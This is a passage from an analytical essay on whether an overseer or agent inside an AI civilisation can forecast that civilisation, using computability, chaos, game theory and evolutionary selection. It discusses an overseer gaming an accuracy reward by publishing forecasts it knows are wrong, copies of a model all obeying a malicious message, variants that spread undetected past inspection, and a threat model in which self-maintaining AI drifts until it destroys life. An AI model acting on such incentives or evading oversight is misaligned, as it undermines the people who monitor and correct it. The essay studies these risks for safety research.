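Alfonseca and colleagues reply that such proofs work only for highly restricted programs and inputs. A machine that could help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would take in the state of the world and run on a general-purpose programming language, so they think it could not be restricted enough. The undecidability theorem does not establish this, because it is a claim about the methods available. It is still a reasonable concern about current AI agents, since nobody can prove much about what a large language model will do. But people can also use a general-purpose language to write programs that are easy to check. Alfonseca and colleagues admit that people use smartphones every day without any proof that an app won't start a nuclear war, but they doubt that a superintelligence would deserve the same confidence.

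Computability theory also supports a more practical worry, that a forecaster could know a system's rules completely and still be unable to wait for the answer. Real computers have finite memory, so the halting problem is solvable for them in principle. An outsider could run the program until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state, after which it would repeat itself forever. But this can take an extremely long time. Alfonseca and colleagues describe a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a very simple design, that has five working states and stops after 47,176,870 steps. One with six states runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps.

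### Forecasts that come true after people hear them

Unlike a forecast told to the contrary agent, a published forecast can be correct even if people change their behaviour when they hear it. Two articles showed this in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, considered forecasts of a market price, and Herbert Simon considered election polls. A forecaster can account for people's reactions by looking for a *fixed point*, a forecast that produces exactly the outcome it describes.

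Suppose an overseer publishes the share *p* of agents that will send work to a certain data centre tomorrow. Agents find a popular centre more attractive, so the actual share is

0.4 + 0.3*p*

If the overseer publishes a forecast that 40% of the agents will use the centre, then 52% of them do. If it then publishes 52%, the actual share is 55.6%. The forecast comes true when *p* = 0.4 + 0.3*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 0.571. If the overseer publishes 57.1%, then about 57.1% of the agents use the centre.

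A forecast of this kind always exists if the actual share changes without jumps as the published share changes. On a graph of the actual share against the published one, the curve starts at or above the line where the two are equal and ends at or below it, so it must meet the line. Simon used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, as did Grunberg and Modigliani. The theorem extends this result to any number of quantities, as long as they stay within bounds.

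The contrary agent escapes prediction because its response jumps between 0 and 1, with no intermediate option. A population of contrary agents can be easier to forecast than one of them. Suppose 1,000 agents avoid crowds, and each stays away from the data centre if the published forecast, *p*, of the share that will come is above its own limit. If the limits are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the actual share is about 1 − *p*, and a forecast of 50% comes true. If every agent has the same limit of 50%, they all stay away when the forecast is above 50% and all come when it is 50% or below, so no forecast is correct. A large population helps the forecaster only if its members respond differently from one another, which copies of one model might not.

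*Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) claims to refute Simon's proof. One criticism of the proof is that people come in whole numbers, so a share of voters can't vary continuously. This makes little difference in a large and varied population. With 1,000 agents, the nearest possible share is never more than 0.05 percentage points from the exact solution.

A more serious difficulty is that the forecaster has to know how people will react. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that this includes knowing how much they will believe the forecast, so a correct forecast might exist without anyone finding it. In the data-centre example, suppose the agents trust the overseer only half as much as it thinks, so that the actual share is 0.4 + 0.15*p*. The forecast of 57.1% would then produce a share of only 48.6%.

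An overseer that makes the same kind of forecast every day can learn from its errors. In Kakade and Foster's model in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, players choose their actions based on a public forecast, and the forecasting method keeps its predictions in line with what has happened. The forecasts are then often close to a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing strategy alone. But Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in well-behaved economies, unless it relies on a very narrow class of data.

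Accuracy is also a poor test of understanding when a forecast can make itself true. Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", as in a bank run. If everyone in a group is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a public forecast can be correct even when the forecaster could not have made a correct private one. An overseer trusted by a population of trackers might have an excellent record simply because the agents followed its forecasts.

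Rewarding an overseer for accuracy might even encourage it to publish forecasts it knows to be wrong. Suppose *p* is now the published probability of a single event, and publishing it makes the true probability *q* = 0.4 + 0.3*p*. A common penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The expected penalty is

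*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = 0.4 − 0.5*p* + 0.4*p*²

which is lowest at *p* = 0.625. But publishing 62.5% makes the true probability 58.75%. The overseer scores slightly better with this wrong forecast than with the correct 57.1%, because it pushes the event away from even odds and so makes it easier to predict. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, study a way of training AI forecasters that removes this incentive. The training treats *q* as fixed when it adjusts the forecast, so the forecaster gets no credit for influencing the outcome. In the example, this leads back to 57.1%.

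### When running the system is the quickest forecast

Astronomers can calculate where a planet will be in a thousand years without following it through every hour in between. The physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed that many systems allow no such shortcut. A process is *computationally irreducible* if no calculation much shorter than the process gives the result. To learn the state of such a process after a million steps, one has to work through about a million steps.

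This would severely limit a forecaster inside an AI civilisation. Suppose an overseer controls 1% of the computing power and has to simulate everything the other agents do. Without shortcuts, it would need about 99 days to simulate one day. Weak emergence is therefore a much greater problem for the parts than for an outsider with a much larger computer, though the outsider would also need to know what inputs people and other outside systems would send. Unlike the diagonal argument, irreducibility applies to ordinary questions and private forecasts.

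But nobody has shown that a population of AI agents is irreducible, and proofs are rare even for much simpler systems. Israeli and Goldenfeld knew of only one proven case among the 256 simplest cellular automata when they wrote *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*. Even if a population were irreducible, that would only rule out a shortcut to the exact result, which an overseer may not need. It could simulate 300 agents instead of 30,000 and scale up the totals. This would work if the smaller group behaved like the larger one, but it would miss behaviour that appears only in very large groups.

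### How quickly small errors grow

Chaos can make a system unpredictable even to a forecaster with enough computing power, because small errors in its information about the starting state grow exponentially. Suppose a quantity ranges from 0 to 1, and an error of one millionth doubles at each step. After 10 steps the error is about one thousandth. After 20 steps it would be 2²⁰ × 0.000001, or about 1.05, which is as large as the whole range, so the forecast is no better than a guess.

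Better measurement extends a forecast only a little. An initial error ε fills the range after log₂(1/ε) steps, so making the measurement a thousand times more precise adds about 10 steps, or about 10 days if each step is a day.

Software avoids part of this problem, since an overseer with access to an agent's memory can copy it exactly. Small differences would still enter through the randomness in a model's output, the timing of messages and the replies of people outside. A reviewer that catches mistakes makes these differences shrink, but a chain of agents that builds on an early mistake may make them grow. In some games, play can also become chaotic when players learn from one another's moves, even if the rules are simple.

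Chaos makes a particular path harder to forecast than an average. Meteorologists can say roughly how warm next July will be in London, but not whether it will rain on a given day. They also run their models many times from slightly different starting points and report how often each outcome occurs. An overseer with enough computing power could do the same with agents. This would give it probabilities, and might also show which events it couldn't predict.

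### Shortcuts at a larger scale

*Coarse-graining* replaces a detailed description with a simpler one that tracks only some large-scale quantities. In 2004, Israeli and Goldenfeld tested whether it could make complicated systems predictable. They used elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. A cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Wolfram numbered them from 0 to 255.

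They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks and replaced each block with a single symbol, throwing away some of the detail. Then they looked for a simpler automaton that could predict the symbols. If *f* is the original rule, *g* the simpler one and C the summary, the test was

C(*f* applied T × *t* times to the starting row) = *g* applied *t* times to C(the starting row)

for every starting row and every number of steps *t*, where T is the number of original steps that one step of the simpler rule covers. In other words, a forecaster who summarises first and then runs the simpler rule must get the same answer as one who runs the full system and summarises at the end. The simpler rule may never make a mistake about the summary.

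Rule 146 is a good example because it produces patterns that appear random. A cell becomes 1 if all three cells are 1, or if exactly one neighbour is 1 and the other two cells are 0. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in threes and recorded a 1 only if all three cells in a block were 1. The resulting automaton is the simpler rule 128, in which a cell stays 1 only if it and both neighbours are 1.

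A solid patch of 1s shows why this works. Under rule 146, the patch loses one cell at each end on every step, and a solid patch of three or more cells can only come from one that was two cells wider. A patch of 101 cells will therefore be a single cell after 50 steps. The forecaster can find this by subtraction, without working out the smaller patterns around the patch.

Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. They failed with the other 16, which are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their equivalents, and did not know whether those rules have no coarse version or their computers were too limited to find one. Prediction is harder than the 240 successes suggest, because many of the rules were simple to start with and some of the coarse versions are about as complicated as the originals.

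Other coarse versions are predictable but nearly useless. Rule 110, the automaton that Israeli and Goldenfeld cite as proven irreducible, can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. They found a summary that turns it into rule 0, under which every cell becomes 0 after one step. The summary records only whether a block of five cells reads 01010, a pattern that rule 110 never produces. A forecaster using it can be certain that this pattern will be absent after the start, but learns nothing else.

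*Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) draws a much broader lesson from this work, suggesting that irreducibility is no obstacle in any natural or social science that has an empirical basis and needs only approximate answers. It describes rule 110 as becoming a much simpler, predictable system. The evidence is too weak to support the broader lesson, because the useful shortcut was for rule 146, which nobody had proved irreducible, and the shortcut for rule 110, the proven case, was trivial.

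Israeli and Goldenfeld show that an irreducible system can have a useful shortcut. They combine rules 110 and 128 in one automaton, where each cell holds a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128. The letters make the whole system irreducible, but anyone who cares only about the digits can forecast them easily. The example is artificial, since the letters never affect the digits, but it shows that an irreducible system need not be unpredictable in every respect that matters.

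### Which outcomes a part might foresee

An AI civilisation could resemble the combined automaton in some respects. Its total use of computing can't exceed what its chips can do, so an overseer could calculate an upper limit on next month's use by counting chips and planned deliveries. Agents with fixed budgets can't together spend more than the sum of those budgets. These forecasts rely on constraints that hold however the agents interact, much as the forecast for rule 146 relies on how solid patches shrink.

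Other large-scale outcomes may depend on details that a summary leaves out. If two message formats are equally good, the whole population might settle on whichever one a few agents happened to use first, as ants do with two equally long routes. A forecaster could predict that one format would win but not which, and the difference would matter if one of them had a security flaw. Averages are also less reliable when local interactions matter a great deal. An ecologist may forecast the mix of species in a forest fairly well without knowing which tree will fill a particular gap, but the arrival of one invasive species can upset the forecast for the whole forest.

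Step 2 therefore can't rest on a general theorem about self-prediction. Complete and infallible self-prediction is impossible, but someone who defends step 2 has to show that no part can forecast the outcomes needed for steering, even approximately. Nobody has shown whether this is true.

It would also be hard to confirm a shortcut by watching the system for a while. Israeli and Goldenfeld could check a shortcut once and rely on it forever, because the rules of a cellular automaton never change. An AI civilisation would keep extending its own system, so a summary that had forecast its behaviour well for a year could stop working after the agents changed how they divided their work.

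## Agents that must predict one another

Unlike the cells of a cellular automaton, the parts of an AI civilisation would make forecasts themselves. An agent that buys computing time, for example, has to guess what other agents will bid, and they have to guess what it will bid. If each agent changes its behaviour whenever it learns something about the others, what it has learned may soon be out of date. Game theorists have studied this problem in simple games, and some of their results support step 2. But most of those results are about forecasting individual moves, and averages are often easier to forecast.

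### Matching pennies

In the game of matching pennies, A and B each put down a penny at the same moment, showing heads or tails. A wins if the pennies match, and B wins if they differ. Suppose each player expects the other to repeat its last move, and plays whatever would beat that move. If both start with heads, the next four rounds go like this:

| Round | A expects | A plays | B expects | B plays | Correct forecast |
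|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | heads | heads | heads | tails | B's |
| 3 | tails | tails | heads | tails | A's |
| 4 | tails | tails | tails | heads | B's |
| 5 | heads | heads | tails | heads | A's |

B forecasts correctly in round 2 and wins by playing tails. A sees this and switches to tails in round 3, so B's next forecast is wrong and A wins. B responds by switching to heads in round 4, which makes A's next forecast wrong. Each correct forecast wins one round and gives the loser a reason to change its move. In round 5 both players are back at heads, and the cycle starts again.

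Someone watching could learn the cycle and forecast every move. A could learn it too and win every round, but only until B noticed and did something else. The advantage of foresight also depends on how many others have it. In *Collective motion of predictive swarms*, simulated agents competed for a resource. A few agents that could predict did better than many simpler ones that could not. When nearly all could predict, the more predictive agents got less of the resource, and even a little prediction made the swarm unlikely to settle down.

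### Rational players who cannot learn to predict

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, prove that in some games cleverer players can't do better than the naive ones in the table. They count a forecast as good if it gets the probabilities approximately right. For example, if the prize in matching pennies is always one dollar, both players can toss their coins. Neither can foresee the other's next move, but each knows that the other will play heads half the time.

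Foster and Young then change the prizes. If both players show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, B buys A a milkshake. If A shows heads and B shows tails, A buys B a coke, and if A shows tails and B shows heads, A buys B a bag of chips. Each player knows its own tastes but not the other's, so neither knows how much the other wants to win.

Suppose B has alternated between tails and heads for ten rounds, most recently playing heads. A predicts tails next and so decides to play tails. But if B is a good forecaster, B predicts this and plays heads, so A's prediction is wrong. The same problem arises whenever both players make a definite choice. For both to forecast well, at least one of them must choose at random, and the other must know the probabilities.

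A perfectly rational player chooses at random only when its options are *exactly* equally good. Suppose B thinks there is a 0.127 probability that A will play heads. If *u* measures how much B values each outcome, B is indifferent only when

0.127*u*(buy cone) + 0.873*u*(eat chips) = 0.127*u*(drink coke) + 0.873*u*(buy shake)

B's forecast can depend only on the moves so far and B's initial beliefs, so only finitely many forecasts are possible at this point. B's tastes could be any numbers within a range, so the probability that they exactly balance the equation for any of these forecasts is zero. At least one player must therefore be forecasting badly.

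This version of the argument covers players who care only about the current round. Foster and Young extend it to players who plan ahead. Their result applies to two-player games in which one side's gain is nearly the other's loss and every equilibrium gives each of a player's moves some chance of being played. They assume that the players are perfectly rational, discount the future at least a little, know only their own payoffs, and learn only from each other's actions. Then, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, meaning that the average squared error of its forecasts does not shrink to zero. The theorem holds for every method of learning and every set of initial beliefs.

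This proof depends on the players being perfectly rational. A perfectly rational player who even slightly prefers heads plays heads every time, whereas a language model usually picks its output partly at random and might choose heads 52% of the time. The proof doesn't cover players like that, though they might still fail to predict each other for a different reason.

The theorem is also about the players, and Foster and Young note that an observer may still find regularities in their average behaviour. In *fictitious play*, for example, each player expects the other to play heads as often as it has in the past. When matching pennies is played this way, the long-run frequencies approach the equilibrium. In the table above, each player shows heads in exactly half of the rounds. An overseer that watched the agents without competing against them or revealing its forecasts would therefore not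 face the players' problem.

### The grain of truth

Eight years earlier, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had proved that rational players can learn to predict one another. As Foster and Young describe the result, each player begins with beliefs about which strategies the others might be using, and updates them as the game goes on. If these beliefs give any positive probability to the strategies the others are really using, the players learn to predict one another with probability one. Kalai and Lehrer called this condition a "grain of truth".

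John Nachbar showed why the condition might be hard to meet. Suppose A and B each believe the other is tossing a biased coin, and want to learn the bias. B has seen A play heads six times in ten. If B began by thinking every bias equally likely, it now puts the chance of heads at 7/12, or about 58%. If B values all the prizes equally, its best reply is to play tails for certain. A, meanwhile, thinks B is a coin and expects roughly even odds. Both players are in fact calculating best replies rather than tossing coins, and neither began with any belief that allowed for this.

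The players could start with a longer list of possible strategies, but their own best replies would then depend on that list and would have to be on it too. Nachbar argued that in games like this one it is difficult to find any plausible set of beliefs that passes the test.

AI agents might find it easier than people do to predict one another. If everyone knew that an agent ran on one of five published models, the others could consider all five and be sure of including the right one. But an agent's strategy also depends on its instructions, its memory and what it expects from the others, so knowing its model would not be enough to predict what the agent will do.

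### When games have many moves

Real agents would have many more options than heads and tails. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, simulated two players with 50 possible moves each. They drew the payoffs at random, then kept them the same while the players learned. Each player gave every move *i* a score *Q*ᵢ and updated it by

*Q*ᵢ(new) = (1 − α)*Q*ᵢ(old) + the average payoff of move *i* against the other player's current strategy

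and then chose move *i* with a probability proportional to e^(β*Q*ᵢ). The number α is the rate at which the player forgets, and β is how strongly it favours moves with high scores. Experimental economists have found that rules of this type describe fairly well how people learn in games.

Play tended to settle down when players forgot quickly and one player's gain was close to the other's loss. When they had long memories and less strongly opposed payoffs, play often cycled or became chaotic. A move could be very likely for a while and then fall to a probability as low as 10⁻⁷².

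Some kinds of chaos are harder to forecast than others. An observer can often predict the near future by finding a past moment that resembled the present and checking what happened next. This becomes harder when more numbers are needed to describe the situation. If each number is recorded on a ten-point scale, three numbers give 1,000 possible situations, but 20 give 10²⁰, and the observer may never see the same one twice. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games (2017)* reports chaos even when two players have two moves each, but only a few numbers are needed to describe it. Much of the chaos that Galla and Farmer found requires many more. They conjecture that some games are unlearnable by any method that relies on past data. If they are right, this would be a problem for a silent overseer as well as for the players.

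How often play becomes chaotic depends on the players' memories and how opposed their interests are, so there is no single figure for it. *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer, 2017) gives a related figure, the share of games that contain a cycle like the one in matching pennies, where each player's best reply to the other's last move leads them round in a loop. When each player has two possible moves, two of the 16 possible arrangements of best replies form such a loop, so one game in eight has a cycle if the payoffs are unrelated. With ten possible moves each and a correlation of −0.7 between the players' payoffs, 97.3% of games have one.

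Play can still settle in a game with a cycle, because the game may also have a stable point. But when Pangallo and colleagues tried six learning rules on 1,000 random games with 20 moves each, players settled less often the more cycles a game had relative to stable points. Under one rule, players thought a step ahead and tried to pre-empt their opponent, but even they sometimes failed to settle.

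Nobody knows how typical these random games are of real ones. Pangallo and colleagues compare them to the random food webs that the ecologist Robert May studied in the 1970s. May found that large random webs tend to be unstable, yet many real ecosystems have lasted a long time, so real ecosystems must differ from random ones. The games that AI agents play could also differ from random games, especially if people design the rules, such as those of auctions, so that play settles.

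### When games have many players

Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the two-player model to larger groups. They simulated up to five players. Larger simulations quickly become impractical, because a game with ten players and ten moves each needs a hundred billion payoffs. For bigger groups they calculated when play would settle if each player had a very large number of moves. With *p* players whose payoffs are unrelated, it settles only if

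α/β > √(e(*p* − 1))

where e is about 2.718. The threshold is about 1.6 for two players, 3.3 for five and 57 for 1,200. For large groups, it is nearly the same when the payoffs are negatively correlated. So as the group grows, the players have to forget faster, or respond less strongly to their scores, for play to settle. Otherwise it is usually chaotic if their interests conflict.

This seems to support step 2 strongly, but the result depends on how one measures β. When many opponents choose at random, the differences between their choices average out, and a player's options have almost the same average payoff. Sanders and colleagues therefore rescale β, which amounts to assuming that players become more sensitive to small differences as the group grows. Under their equations, players who did not become more sensitive would barely distinguish between their options, and play would be more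 likely to settle as the group grew. So the result does not show that adding players is enough to produce chaos.

When the players' interests are aligned, long memories tend instead to produce many possible stable outcomes, and the starting point determines which one the group reaches. An overseer could forecast that the agents would settle into one of these outcomes, but it might need to know a lot about their early moves to forecast which one.

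### Predicting a stronger player

Agents may also differ in ability. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *Unpredictability of AI* that people can't consistently predict the specific actions of an AI that is smarter than they are, even if they know its goals. He reasons that if you could always predict what it would do, you could do the same thing yourself and would be just as smart.

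The argument works fairly well in chess. A beginner who could predict every move of a grandmaster could play like one. But the beginner can still predict who will win. In the rating system that chess players use, a player who is rated *d* points higher than the opponent has an expected score of

1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. An advantage of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91, and 800 points gives 0.99. The larger the gap, the less the beginner understands the moves and the more certain the result is.

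Yampolskiy's argument is weaker for software. An overseer that can run a copy of a stronger agent on the same inputs may learn what the agent will do without being able to work it out itself. This doesn't make the overseer as capable as the agent, because the copy does the reasoning.

Predicting the result without predicting the moves is also harder outside chess. Everyone knows that a chess player is trying to win, but an overseer may be wrong about what a strong agent is trying to do. Knowing that an agent is strong also helps less when its opponent is equally strong. A beginner watching two equally strong grandmasters can't tell who will win. In a population of highly capable agents with conflicting goals, a weaker overseer might predict that they would beat it, but not which of them would beat the others.

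### Copies of one model

Some of these difficulties might disappear if the agents were copies of one another. *AGIs as collectives* argues that even a developer who trained only one AGI would have strong incentives to copy it many times, because the copies could do more useful work. Each copy can try to predict what another will do by working out what it would do itself in the same position.

This assumes that the two copies have similar instructions and information, and it works best when they want the same thing. For example, two copies that need to meet but can't communicate may both think of the same place. In matching pennies, copies still have opposite aims, so A has to imagine being B. But B would be imagining being A, and the reasoning could go on forever.

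Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 1,000 agents receive a malicious message, and each has a 10% chance of obeying it. If they respond independently, about 100 will obey, usually between 80 and 120. If they are copies that always respond alike, there is a 90% chance that none will obey and a 10% chance that all 1,000 will. An overseer who tries the message on one copy can predict what all the others will do. If nobody runs this test, the damage could be ten times as great as with independent agents.

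Predicting agents' mistakes does not help an overseer that fails to recognise them as mistakes. An overseer that runs on the same model as the agents might correctly predict that they will all obey the message, and see nothing wrong with that. Shared errors also make additional reviewers less useful. Three reviewers who each miss 10% of flaws will all miss the same flaw only one time in 1,000 if their errors are independent, but one time in ten if they always miss the same flaws.

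### Agents that read each other's code

Foster and Young's players learn only from actions, but programs could read each other's source code. Suppose two companies' agents must each decide whether to share data. Both would gain if both shared, but each would gain more by withholding while the other shared. One solution is for both companies to submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, share. Otherwise withhold." Both agents then share. Neither company can do better by submitting something else, because the other agent would then withhold. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called this a *program equilibrium* in 2004.

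The identical-program test is fragile because a single extra space in one program's code could make the agents withhold. They could instead simulate each other, but A would have to simulate B simulating A, and so on without end. The programs can avoid this if each shares without checking 5% of the time, and otherwise simulates the other and copies its choice. The chain of simulations then ends after 20 levels on average.

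All this assumes that each agent can see the other's real code and be sure that nothing else is running. Rival companies would often refuse to show their code. Seeing the code also helps less with language models than with simple programs. Two agents could check that they have identical models by comparing the files, but if the files differ, neither agent can learn much about what the other will do by reading the billions of numbers in them.

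A more theoretical answer is the *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about the probability that a program will produce a given output, even when the program itself consults the oracle. Suppose the contrary agent asks the oracle whether it is more likely to choose 1 than 0, and then does the opposite. The oracle can answer "yes" or "no" with equal probability, so the agent chooses 1 with probability one half. Since neither choice is more likely, neither answer is a mistake.

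Researchers have used such a device to construct a class of agents whose beliefs contain a grain of truth about one another, which addresses the difficulty Nachbar raised. This works because the oracle has access to the agents' programs, including their goals, and not only to their past moves. So a group of agents can all predict one another's probabilities correctly without logical contradiction. But no ordinary computer can answer all the questions the oracle would have to answer, and the construction doesn't provide a way to predict real agents with little computation.

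### Agents that share aims

Agents would have less reason to outguess each other if they wanted the same things. Wei Dai (2019) argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that AGIs could make much larger organisations practical. The cost of coordinating human employees grows faster than the company does, partly because employees have aims of their own. If all the AGIs in a company were aligned to one person, that part of the cost would disappear. A country run this way might outcompete countries that refused to do so.

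If Wei Dai is right, competition could itself produce large groups of agents with a single aim. Matching pennies would then be a poor model of how agents interact within a group, though the groups might still compete with one another. The argument assumes that developers can align AGIs to a particular person. Even agents that shared an aim would still have different information.

Agents with shared aims don't always settle into stable behaviour either. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2025) models a very large population that repeatedly chooses between two options, each of which gets worse as more agents choose it. The agents' incentives are strongly aligned, because everyone benefits from avoiding congestion. If they all learn slowly enough, they settle at the best split for the population as a whole. If they all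 learn fast enough, and one option is worse than the other with the same number of users, the population's behaviour becomes chaotic.

Suppose the options are two data centres, and the best split sends 30% of the agents to the smaller one. If *x* is the share that goes there today and *a* is the speed of learning, then in the simplest version of the model, where all the agents are alike, tomorrow's share is

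*x*/(*x* + (1 − *x*)e^(*a*(*x* − 0.3)))

With *a* = 3 and a starting share of 20%, the share rises to 25%, then 28%, then 29%, and approaches 30%. With *a* = 20, it goes from 20% to 65%, then 0.2%, 40%, 8% and 88%. The agents rush to the smaller centre when they see it is quiet, then rush away when they see it is crowded.

Even so, Bielawski and colleagues prove that long-run average use always matches the best split, here 30%, whatever the agents believed at the start and however fast they learn. An overseer could therefore forecast next year's average use very well. Not knowing each day's use can still do harm, because a data centre built for 30% of the agents might fail on the day that 88% arrive. The agents also do worse on average than they would if the split had settled.

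### From game theory to language models

The players in these models are equations, and language-model agents differ from them in several ways. A language model's parameters usually stay the same while it works, so it learns mainly from its instructions, messages and notes. It doesn't keep a numerical score for every option. Unlike Foster and Young's players, it can also say what it intends to do, though other agents would need some reason to believe it.

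Much of the agents' work is also unlike matching pennies. An agent that writes code and another that tests it both do better when each knows what the other will do, so they have reason to be predictable. The results about conflict are more relevant to agents with different owners that bid against each other, negotiate prices, or attack and defend computer systems. These agents have a reason to be unpredictable, and their owners may train them to be.

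Bielawski and colleagues' result may be easier to apply, because it requires only that agents react strongly to the same information. Thousands of agents that read the same report on queue lengths and immediately move their work could behave much like the fast learners in the model. Operators could measure this by changing the report slightly and counting how many agents moved their work. If too many did, operators could slow the agents' reactions or tell each agent separately where to send its work.

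The models also keep the players and payoffs fixed throughout. An agent that had learned to predict its rivals would have to start again, at least in part, whenever the rivals' owners replaced them with a new model.

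## Parts that are replaced and selected over time

An overseer that studies an AI civilisation learns about its current agents, which may soon be replaced. Suppose the overseer needs three months of records to learn how the agents behave, and each month their owners replace half of them at random. When the overseer finishes, only one in eight of the original agents is left. What it learned still applies if the new agents are copies of the old ones. A company can also replace most of its staff over ten years and stay fairly predictable, because new people take over the old jobs. So replacement supports step 2 only if the new parts differ from the old ones in ways that no part foresees.

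The systems theorist Forrest Landry argues that this will happen to any AI system that maintains itself, and that the system can't prevent it. Remmelt Ellen, who calls Landry his mentor, and Will Petillo have explained the theory to people who work on AI safety. They call it substrate-needs convergence, after the claim that such a system will gradually change to suit the needs of its physical material, until the Earth is unfit for living things. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to a series of posts on the theory, limits it to AI that could form a fully self-sufficient machine ecosystem. No such system exists, since people still mine the metals, make the chips and repair the power stations.

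### The theory, premise by premise

Petillo summarises the theory in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* without saying whether he accepts it. His version has eight premises and a conclusion:

1. No system can fully sense, model or act on the world around it.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself has effects that it cannot foresee.
3. Some of its new components will therefore do more to promote growth than the system intended.
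4. Selection favours those components over the ones that serve the system's original goals.
5. Preventing this would take more control than any system could have.
6. Over time, the components that best meet their own needs replace the others.
7. Machines and living things need incompatible physical conditions.
8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over living things.
9. So the system eventually destroys all biological life, whatever goals it started with.

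The theory treats even a single AI as a population of components. A component can be a chip, a factory robot, a piece of code or a stored note, so most could not form expectations. The population changes over time because the system has to replace worn-out hardware and revise its code to keep working.

Premises 3 and 4 do not require any component to want growth. Suppose an agent writes a note in shared memory advising agents to request twice as much computing time as a task seems to need. Agents that follow this advice finish more of their work, so other agents copy the note into their own instructions. The note spreads and the system's demand for computing grows, although no agent intended either.

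The system might notice the note and delete it. Ellen supports premise 5 by arguing that control reaches fewer effects than selection does. A system can correct an effect only if it can sense the effect, model it well enough to judge it, and act on it. Selection works through any effect that helps a component last or spread, including effects nobody measures. Ellen also argues that the share of effects a system can control shrinks as the system gains components.

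Petillo compares the danger to cancer. The immune system destroys most cancerous cells, but some escape and kill the host. He leaves open whether an intelligent system would do better or worse. Most people live for decades with the immune system's imperfect protection, so the risk depends heavily on how often a dangerous component escapes.

### From lost goals to extinction

The first six premises are about whether a system can keep its own goals. The claim that people would die out needs separate support, and step 2 does not depend on it. A system could drift far from its original goals, and become unpredictable to all its parts, without making the Earth uninhabitable.

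Petillo illustrates incompatible needs with chip factories, which make silicon wafers using temperatures and chemicals that would kill people. People already live near these factories, so the danger would come from expansion. Petillo argues that people have a reason to limit their industry because they depend on the living world, and that a self-sufficient AI would have no such reason.

One commenter suggested that the AI could move to a distant galaxy. Ellen answers such suggestions by saying that a population of machines does not make decisions as a single agent. Even if most of them left, selection would favour any that stayed and used the Earth's resources. Her argument is reasonable if the machines have no common authority, but it assumes that nothing could enforce a decision to leave, which is much the same as assuming premise 5.

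Landry estimates that selection among the components would cause extinction across the whole ecosystem in less than 500 years. Ellen expects such speed partly because machines could make new hardware in days or months, and because new components could reuse existing functions. These are good reasons to expect faster change than in biological evolution, but the 500-year figure doesn't follow from them and is best read as Landry's own judgement.

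### How a rare variant takes over

A small advantage can be enough to make a rare component common. Suppose one agent in a million carries a variant of some piece of code, and in each generation the variant leaves 1% more copies than the original. The odds of finding the variant rather than the original then grow by a factor of 1.01 per generation. They become even after *g* generations, where

0.000001 × 1.01^*g* = 1

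This gives *g* = ln(1,000,000)/ln(1.01), or about 1,390. That many generations would take nearly 35,000 years for humans, at 25 years per generation, but less than four years for agents that copied their code once a day and 58 days for agents that copied it every hour. For the first 690 generations, fewer than one agent in a thousand carries the variant, so an overseer that examined 50 agents at random would have at most a 5% chance of seeing it.

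The calculation ignores luck. In standard models of population genetics, a single new variant with a 1% advantage has about a 2% chance of spreading, because it usually dies out while it is still rare. It would have to arise about 50 times, on average, before it spread.

Inspection can also stop it. If the overseer finds and removes just 1% of the variant's copies in each generation, the odds are multiplied by 1.01 × 0.99 = 0.9999, and the variant slowly declines. The overseer can therefore miss most copies, as long as it removes them slightly faster than the advantage adds them.

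Ellen replies that inspection is also a form of selection, because it removes the components whose dangerous effects it can detect and leaves the others to spread. A variant that the tests can't detect keeps its full 1% advantage, however often the overseer runs them.

### Exact copies and learned changes

If the agents copy their code exactly, the variant may never arise. Biological evolution depends heavily on copying errors, but software can almost eliminate them. A computer can calculate a short fingerprint of a file and its copy, and discard the copy if the fingerprints differ. With a 256-bit fingerprint, the chance of missing a random error is about one in 10⁷⁷.

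Ellen accepts that computers can correct errors in individual bits with high confidence, and that backups work well in aircraft, where the software is not constantly changing. But he thinks the changes that matter arise when a self-maintaining system learns new code from its surroundings, connects old components in new ways or replaces hardware that it can't copy perfectly. The system's safeguards suit the functions it had when they were designed, and it can't know how it will behave after learning something it does not yet understand. Exact copying may even help selection, because it preserves a successful variant once learning has produced one.

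This reply fits today's agents fairly well. Thousands of them can run on identical models while their notes, instructions and tools differ. Their owner could start them all each day with the same approved notes, which would erase anything that had spread the day before, but also anything useful the agents had learned. If the owner kept only the changes that passed an inspection, some harmful ones might pass too.

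### Plans against drift

A capable system might foresee that it could drift and take precautions. In the discussion of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, one commenter suggested that it could stop modifying itself, or merge its subsystems so that none could grow at the expense of the others. It could also build 100 layers of defence, so that if one malfunctioned, the other 99 would report it for replacement. Evolution would then have to corrupt all 100 at once. Another commenter pointed out that people already run complicated systems with very low failure rates by building in backups and not working at the limit of their abilities, so that small errors cancel out instead of accumulating.

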